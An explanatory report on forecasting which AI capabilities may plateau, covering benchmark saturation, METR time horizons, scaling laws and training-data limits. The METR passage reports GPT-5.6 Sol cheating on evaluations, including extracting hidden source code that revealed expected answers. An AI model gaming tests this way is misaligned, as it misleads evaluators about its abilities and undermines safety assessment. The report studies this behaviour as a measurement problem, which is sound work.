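# Which AI capabilities could stop improving while others speed up, and what that means for safety

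## What it means for an AI capability to stop improving

An AI capability is what an AI system can do on a given kind of task, such as translating a contract, finding a fault in a program or folding a shirt. Capabilities improve at different rates, and some may slow for years while others speed up. Researchers estimate capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark saturation occurs when the score stops rising because the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, even though the capability may still be improving.

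Capability saturation is a lasting slowdown in the improvement of the capability itself, caused by a real limit. Improvement seldom stops entirely. Suppose a skill that used to double every year now takes five years to double. Over ten years, it will improve fourfold instead of about a thousandfold, so a forecaster who misses the slowdown will greatly overestimate its progress.

### How models get better

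Most current systems are built around a large language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text and other data, a stage called pretraining. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and its success by the loss, which shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from the simple process of pretraining.

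In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not capture these gains. In Kaplan's examples, relayed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

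Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is much easier to produce for some tasks than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and even then nobody can be sure what caused them. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives easy checking as a reason mathematics and coding pulled ahead, because it lets researchers generate a robust reward signal. In this report, a checkable task is one whose result a computer can score quickly and reliably.

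Developers can also spend more computation when they run the finished model. This inference compute lets the model work for longer before answering, or make many attempts at the same problem. Developers train "reasoning models" with reinforcement learning to write out such working. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change in pace in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

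The remaining source of improvement is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Halving the computation a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Algorithmic progress can therefore keep a capability improving after the supply of chips or electricity stops growing.

### Why each step costs more than the last

With methods held fixed, extra computation brings diminishing returns, and for pretraining the relation has roughly followed a power law:

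error = k × C^(−a)

Here C is the amount of computation, and k and a are constants, with a usually well below 1. Under this rule, cutting the error by a given percentage requires multiplying C by the same factor each time. The invented figures below illustrate this for a model that gets 40% of its questions wrong after a run of 10^24 FLOP. In this example, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the remaining errors.

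| Training computation (illustrative) | Error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40.0% | |
| 10^25 FLOP | 32.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25.6% | 6.4 points |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20.5% | 5.1 points |

The last step adds a hundred times as much computation as the first but brings a smaller improvement. Halving the error takes about 1,300 times the computation.

Progress can still look steady. If the developer in this example raises computation tenfold every two years, the error falls by a fifth every two years, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line doesn't show that computation is multiplying. If a chip shortage stretches each tenfold increase to four years, progress is half as fast, even though nobody's methods have got worse. A forecaster extending a straight trend therefore has to ask which inputs were growing and whether that growth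 can continue.

Whether the table shows a slowdown depends on the measure. The gains shrink in percentage points but stay the same as percentages of the remaining error. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that AI has no scale for "better" that works like Celsius does for "hotter", where each step is always the same amount. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or has hit a wall, therefore hold only relative to a stated measure.

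The curve itself can also change slope. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

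More computation can hardly explain a bend like that. If OpenAI's training computation had doubled each year before the bend (a deliberately low figure, for illustration), it would have had to grow about 128-fold a year afterward to produce the new slope with unchanged methods. Better methods probably account for most of the change, perhaps together with training data that more closely resembles the test. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation of the title's claim, which seems right for code. But the figures come from one company and one kind of text, so they don't show how much pretraining is improving on subjects where good data is scarce.

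### Three ways to level off

A task ceiling is the best performance any system can achieve on a task. In noughts and crosses, a careful child soon learns never to lose, and no human or machine can do better against an opponent who also makes no mistakes. Task ceilings are permanent, and reaching one is not a sign of weakness in the player.

An input limit is a shortage of the data, electricity, chips or time that developers need to build or run better models. It can stop a capability from improving even when people want better models and developers know how to build them, just as a full oven stops a bakery from making more bread. The bakery can add a second oven, but a shortage of time is harder to fix, because extra bakers can't make dough rise in five minutes.

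A capability has reached a price limit when it exists but costs more to use than it is worth. Someone in town can surely repair a broken toaster, for example, but nobody asks because the repair costs more than a new one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the median use of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) at $2,400 per researcher per day in October 2026, at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. A leading AI company may consider this a bargain, but a public library would not, even if the agents could do all of its cataloguing.

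### The limit that sets the pace

Several limits usually apply to one capability, and the one it reaches first is the binding limit. In a hypothetical case, a skill has enough training data until 2031 and enough chips until 2029, but depends on laboratory trials that cannot go any faster after 2027. The time these trials take is then the binding limit. Doubling the supply of chips would not improve the skill in 2028, so a forecast based only on chips would be too optimistic. If someone finds a way to shorten the trials, chips become the binding limit instead.

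This also explains why a shortage of something every model uses, such as electricity, need not slow every capability equally. Some tasks take far more computation than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that answering a legal question takes 2,000 tokens and rebuilding a large program takes 200 million. A data centre short of power could answer 100,000 questions with what it saves by declining one rebuild. Training widens the gap, because reinforcement learning on long tasks requires many long attempts. A power shortage would do little to slow a household robot that is held back by a lack of training data. Companies with too little power will also tend to serve the customers who pay most, so skills with small markets will tend to get power last.

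### Measuring capability in hours of human work

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so forecasters often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

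A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The model typically finishes the tasks it can complete several times faster than a person. Its odds of success are about even across two-hour tasks overall, but not on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single horizon cannot describe AI capabilities as a whole.

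According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. That length falls sharply when higher reliability is required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates from a May 2026 report as about 12 hours at 50% success, but only about an hour and a half at 80%.

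Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so their recent doublings have been harder to achieve.

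A more serious doubt is whether the horizon carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work and 41 times as long as those Google did. His benchmark figures are converted from a capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large would remain even after a substantial correction.

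### Jagged progress

Even within AI research, a capability can lag behind others and still be improving. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added work that calls for judgement, including designing a new evaluation of AI models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-made designs useful, although the same generation of models could finish a week of programming. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

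OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar split between the tasks its own agents do well and those they do badly. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Here too, weak results don't necessarily mean that a capability has stopped improving. The agents' success rate on tasks that take humans four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, The Rundown AI reports, although researchers had also changed which tasks they gave them.

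Outside software, the contrasts between capabilities can be odder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026, with data to about March) reports that an AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model read an analogue clock correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. It also reports that robots succeeded at 89.4% of manipulation tasks in a simulation but 12% of real household tasks.

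This pattern is commonly called "jagged". The business scholar Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that human ideas of difficulty do not predict. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick argues that even small weaknesses can block a whole job, because a system works only as well as its worst component. He cites a team that used AI to reproduce 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, a job that would take people about 12 work-years. A person still had to stay involved because the AI could not email authors for unpublished data, even though this gap accounted for less than 1% of the errors. Factors other than ability can also be bottlenecks. AI may find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials still need patients and months of observation.

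According to Mollick, Tomas Pueyo argues that jaggedness will stop mattering because human ability is mostly fixed and fast-improving AI will eventually exceed it even where AI is weakest. Mollick replies that some weaknesses, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be harder to fix than people expect. Settling the disagreement requires evidence about whether each weakness is improving.

Mollick also uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the single problem that holds back a whole system. When AI companies concentrate on such a problem and solve it, the tasks it held back can improve suddenly. For example, AI-made presentation slides improved abruptly once image generators could draw legible text. A long plateau is therefore weak evidence that the plateau is permanent, unless the forecaster knows which limit caused it.

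To forecast a particular capability, a forecaster first checks whether the capability has slowed or the test can no longer measure improvement. The forecaster then estimates the size and timing of possible limits, including training data, electricity, chips, time and the cost of a finished task. Only some of these limits will constrain the capability, so the next step is to work out which ones apply and combine the estimates into a dated forecast with a range that reflects the uncertainty. The safety consequences come last because they depend on which capabilities arrive first. If AI can hack well but judges research poorly, the world needs different protections than if the reverse is true.

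## First step: telling a worn-out test from a stalled capability

When scores on a benchmark stop rising, either the models have stopped getting better at the task or the benchmark can no longer measure their improvement. The second can happen when models already score near the maximum, so their scores have little room to rise even if they keep improving.

The level at which scores flatten helps distinguish a worn-out test from a stalled capability. Scores stuck at 97% have almost no room to rise, so they are weak evidence of whether the capability is still improving. If scores flatten at 35%, with plenty of room left, the models may have stalled, but the test may also contain faulty questions or too few questions to detect a modest gain.

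### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives these situations different names. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation can end abruptly when someone introduces a new method, such as training models to reason at length, and the scores spread out again.

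If a benchmark covers a skill properly, near-perfect scores mean that models have mastered it. But when scores level off near the top of a narrow or easy test, readers may mistakenly conclude that the wider skill has stopped improving.

Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 text-only benchmarks from developers' technical reports and widely cited papers, and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be chance. But in a regression that included all the properties the researchers had recorded, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

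Keeping the questions secret, a common defence against models memorising the answers, made no measurable difference to how long benchmarks lasted. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

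### How the saturation index works

The ratings come from an index that compares the gap between top models with the margin of error. Let s1 be the best score, s5 the fifth-best and n the number of questions:

n_eff = √n

SE = √[ (s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / n_eff ]

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly how far the gap might move by luck alone. R is the gap divided by SE. S runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the top scores are hard to tell apart. The researchers call 0.3 to 0.7 moderate saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

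The unusual step is using n_eff, the "effective" number of questions, where standard statistics would use the actual number, n. Some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands. Taking the square root shrinks these differences, so that the largest benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90% on a benchmark of 400 questions (invented figures). The choice of n_eff then decides the verdict:

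| | n_eff = √n = 20 | n_eff = n = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 9.0 points | 2.0 points |
| R | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Rating | very high | moderate |

The models and questions are the same in every column. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across their whole sample, only 18.3% of benchmarks kept their rating, although the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on the square root. Using n instead would lower S for every benchmark and shrink that share. The formula also helps explain why larger tests appear less saturated, since a larger n lowers S whenever there is any gap.

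The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, so a forecaster has to look at the scores themselves. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, which means the top models are always near it. If the two scores in the example were 32% and 30%, S would be 0.98, higher than before, even though two-thirds of the test's questions would still be unsolved.

Question-by-question results are better still. In the example, the two models answered 368 and 360 questions correctly. If we treat these scores as coming from different tests, the gap is one standard error, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same percentage scores would reach that threshold only with about 1,570 questions. But suppose the leader solved every question the other model did, plus eight more. If the models were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 128 chance that all eight disagreements favoured the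 same model. The leader is then very probably better, even though the benchmark is very highly saturated according to the index.

### METR's ruler runs out

A time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it can become too easy. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, as Understanding AI explains. In 2026 the best models began to solve some of METR's hardest tasks, and by February METR (2026) considered even its expanded suite nearly saturated. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more.

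The estimates became correspondingly vague:

| Model and date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
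| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Running the models more times on the same tasks wouldn't have helped much. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that models, which normally attempted each task six times, either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Thirty runs on five tasks therefore give little more information than one run on each, and happening to be good at one of the five tasks can raise a model's measurement by many hours.

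Cheating can also make a test result unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR made three estimates of the model's time horizon by scoring such attempts differently, including one of 11 hours and one of more than 270, and considered none of them robust. For its safety assessment, it therefore relied mainly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

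Analysis choices also matter more in this range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had affected recent models most. The correction lowered those models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

A forecaster who wants to know whether progress has stalled needs the growth rate, which has held up much better than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long, for example, doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

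In November METR released a test suite that can measure longer time horizons. This suite, from Kinniment and colleagues, produced the week-long horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time. It should separate strong models much better than a suite with five long tasks. Its main weakness, according to Faisal, is that most of the human times are estimates. Long tasks are expensive to build and test, and few people will spend weeks on one just to provide a comparison.

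An error confined to the long tasks would distort the trend. If METR's estimates were accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true values for week-long ones, one of the doublings between them would be false, adding 3.6 months of apparent progress. That would make a forecast somewhat less accurate, but it is far too small an error to hide a plateau lasting years.

Tasks may also get harder for AI at an uneven rate as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise slowly over some future range of task lengths and steeply over another. Steadily improving models would move quickly through the first range and then seem to stall in the second. To check for this, Fithian suggests estimating each task's difficulty from the models' own results and plotting it against the time the task takes humans. If the line is steep where the horizon has flattened, the models may be improving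 as fast as before.

### When the test has faults

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automated tests that check a model's solution. For some time it was the standard measure of AI coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an example of how a plateau can come from the evaluation rather than from a limit on ability.

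Memorised answers raise scores, while bad tests lower them. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests for 10% of the problems reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would score about 90%. A model could score higher only by matching details that the tests require but the problem statement omits, most easily by remembering the original solution. Above 90%, a rising score would mostly reflect memory, and a flat score would not be evidence of poor programming.

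Scores on a faulty benchmark can therefore level off at a point that looks like a natural limit. Auditing the failed problems is the only way to find the highest achievable score.

### Did progress bend in June 2025?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data might already show a slowdown. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential, climbs fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. In their fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025.

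The sigmoid matched the data far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison favours the sigmoid, as the researchers acknowledge. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they tested it on the same data they used to fit it. They also fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. A 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the squared error, while a 100% miss on a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. The score therefore depends mostly on the few most recent models.

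METR had explained earlier why it didn't fit a sigmoid: the early part of the curve says almost nothing about the ceiling. The formula shows why:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(rt + c)))

Here h is the horizon, t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and c shifts the curve in time. Well before the inflection point, h is almost exactly K × e^(rt + c). Doubling K and subtracting 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) from c leaves that expression unchanged. Both curves therefore fit the early data almost equally well, so we can't determine K from that data.

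The table below compares two invented sigmoids that both start near one hour and initially double each period. One has a ceiling of 64 hours, and the other's ceiling is 100 times higher.

| Period | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 6,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 |
| 8 | 51 | 246 |
| 10 | 60 | 883 |

In period 4 the curves are only 20% apart, but the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. With measurements that rough, nobody could tell which curve the models were on until the lower one had clearly bent.

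The simple sigmoid, with its inflection point in June 2025, was wrong within months. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can hardly be much above four and a half hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. METR then moved to a larger set of tasks, which makes later comparisons less exact, but the bottom of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is nearly twice that ceiling.

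Cotra, who works at METR, had instead extended the exponential, adding a little for a possible speed-up. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too low.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which overall capability depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. It put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and diverged from METR's exponential in about July. It has also fared badly. On METR's November suite, horizons double every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original 2025 study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a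 half before, as measured by Epoch AI's separate capabilities index.

The reasoning behind the two-part model is still useful. If overall capability is the product of several technologies and each follows its own sigmoid, the total can grow exponentially for years. If three technologies each add one unit to the growth rate, the rate falls from three units to two when the first levels off, then to one and to zero as the others follow. Growth continues at full speed only if new technologies arrive in time. Ge and colleagues presented their forecast as a plausible alternative, not a refutation, and said that the data alone couldn't settle the matter. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore needs evidence about what will stop and when, not just a better-fitting curve.

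### Joining many tests on one scale

When one benchmark wears out, researchers can switch to a harder one, but then they need some way to connect the old scores to the new. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, D, and another, a, for how sharply scores rise with capability:

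expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose, with invented scores and a set to 1, that an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model gets 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and the newest model takes only the hard one and gets 60%. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, the old model's capability is also 0. The newer model links the other two because it took both benchmarks. Its 90% puts its capability at 2.2, and its 20% then puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 3.6. The newest model's 60% on the hard benchmark puts its capability at 4.0.

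The link works only while scores are some distance from the ceiling. In the same example, an increase from 50% to 50.5% would add 0.02 to the estimated capability. An increase from 99% to 99.5% would add 0.7, about 35 times as much, although both changes could come from the same small number of questions. If every benchmark in the index were near its ceiling, the index would be no better than the individual benchmarks at detecting progress, so people still have to keep writing harder tests.

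The index has other faults. Memorised answers and undetected cheating raise C just as real ability does. A single number also hides uneven progress, because rapid gains in coding can outweigh a stall in some other skill. The index is good evidence about whether AI in general has slowed, but poor evidence about any particular capability. Its units also have no everyday meaning, unlike a time horizon, which can be read in hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining so many tests.

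Neither the index nor a time horizon is enough to tell how much a capability has improved in practice, because a score can overstate progress when it rises and understate it when it stays flat. The gap that Naam found between benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI has been widening. Between June and October 2026, the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest, perhaps partly because staff gave better models harder work.

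### A checklist for a flat line

1. Find the benchmark's real ceiling. Look for an audit of the questions that the best models still fail, and don't assume that 100% is possible.
2. Compare the gap between successive models with the margin of error, using question-by-question results if they are public.
3. Check that the newest models still fail a good number of the hardest tasks. If only a handful of tasks are that hard, the estimate is mostly noise.
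4. Find out whether the models could have memorised the answers, and how the testers scored cheating.
5. Look up the same models on a newer or harder test of the same skill. If they are still improving there, the old test has worn out.
6. If scores stay flat across several generations of models, on at least two sound tests with room to spare, treat the capability as slowing and start looking for the limit responsible.

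## Second step: working out when training data runs out, and for which skills

To estimate when training data will run out, a forecaster needs to know how much usable data exists, how much a training run of a given size uses, and how fast training runs are growing.

### How much data there is

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web (the pages search engines can find) holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. Another part of the same analysis gives the figure as 500 trillion tokens, which would be a quarter less text, but other uncertainties are much larger. The total could be as low as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing public collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they can also use private text.

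Much of the web is junk. Cleaning web data to make the FineWeb dataset removed about 85% of the tokens. But models can train on good text more than once, and developers can add images and video. Allowing for these factors, Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion (20,000 trillion) usable tokens by 2030. Its high-end example starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. This stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80%, and training on the rest ten times gives 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 quadrillion.

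*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, gives a narrower estimate that covers only public text written by people. It puts the stock at 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In 2022 the group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The usable stock depends heavily on method and could grow again, since neither increase came from finding new text.

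### Converting tokens into FLOP

The usual approximation for the computation in a pretraining run is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens. If a developer uses k tokens for each parameter, then N = D/k and C = 6D²/k. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, published in 2022, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation, so C = 0.3D². A stock of 400 trillion tokens supports a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, while a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens.

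Developers often use many more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The best ratio is also higher for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) combines a study of sparse models with measurements from Meta's Llama 3 and estimates the ratio at 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek went well past that with the larger of its two new models, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

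| Tokens per (active) parameter | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP | Largest run on 400 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion | 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100 | 41 trillion | 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 240 | 63 trillion | 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 670 | 106 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The choice of ratio affects the date less than the table suggests. In Epoch AI's analysis, training computation grows fourfold a year. Because C rises with the square of D, this only doubles the data needed each year, so each doubling of the usable stock delays the shortage by one year. Going from 20 tokens per parameter to 100 brings the shortage forward by a little over a year, while going from a stock of 400 trillion tokens to 20 quadrillion delays it by five or six years. Most of the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from the size of the stock, especially how often models can reuse text and whether video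 counts.

The growth rate matters just as much. If training computation only doubles each year, all these intervals become twice as long.

### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, found that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. It concluded that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data in general would not. Published dataset sizes have since fallen behind that trend. The largest known dataset in mid-2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, so at that rate the largest would have reached about 110 trillion by mid-2026. Nesov lists datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens from 2025. In 2026, DeepSeek used 33 trillion, Nvidia used 25 trillion for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion.

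Anyone can download the weights of all these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their datasets, which may be much larger. The DeepSeek figures show why training on a lot of data per parameter hasn't used up the stock of data. By the formula above, that run took only about 10^25 FLOP.

The 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated is about nine times the 33 trillion used in mid-2026. If the data used doubles every year, it will reach 300 trillion in roughly the second half of 2029. If it grows 2.7-fold a year, that date moves up to 2028, and if computation only doubles each year, it slips to late 2032. A company already secretly using 100 trillion tokens would get there in early 2028 if its data use doubled every year. The original forecast of 2026 to 2032 has held up reasonably well, though the early end now looks unlikely.

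Progress would continue after that date, because developers could make models larger while keeping the dataset fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more computation before levelling off. If computation grows fourfold a year, that is a little over three more years of progress.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to repeat it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the standard result, from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023: training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but after that the benefit of more computation falls quickly.

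Newer methods get more out of each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave models only 200 million tokens but as much computation as the models could use. With the standard recipe, repeated passes over the text eventually made the models worse, because they memorised it. The researchers then raised weight decay, which keeps parameters close to zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the best this combination could achieve.

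In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, making up to 960 passes over 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, taught each one partly from the predictions of the version before, and combined the versions. The combination performed as well as a standard baseline trained on about 13 times as much data.

If they held at full scale, a fivefold gain would postpone the shortage by more than two years and a 13-fold gain by almost four. But DeepSeek's dataset is 330,000 times the size of the one in *q0*, and the *q0* model had 18 parameters per token, while the Chinchilla rule calls for 0.05. Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest their gain persists with more data, but nobody has published a test on a dataset close to the size of DeepSeek's. These methods also use far more computation per token, so they help only developers with spare chips.

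### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, that adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as all the text. But the figure of 22 is a guess about future encoding methods. One existing model used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same images and video would come to 20 quadrillion tokens, with nothing more to learn from.

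Token counts therefore can't show how much video would help a model once text runs out. That depends on transfer, meaning how much learning from one kind of data improves skill with another, and Epoch AI found little research on it. A forecaster can reasonably count video in full for visual skills, but should discount it steeply for skills such as legal drafting.

### Text written by models

Developers already use enormous quantities of synthetic data, meaning data that models generate. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rewriting good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Rewriting gives a model more ways to learn a fact but doesn't add many new facts.

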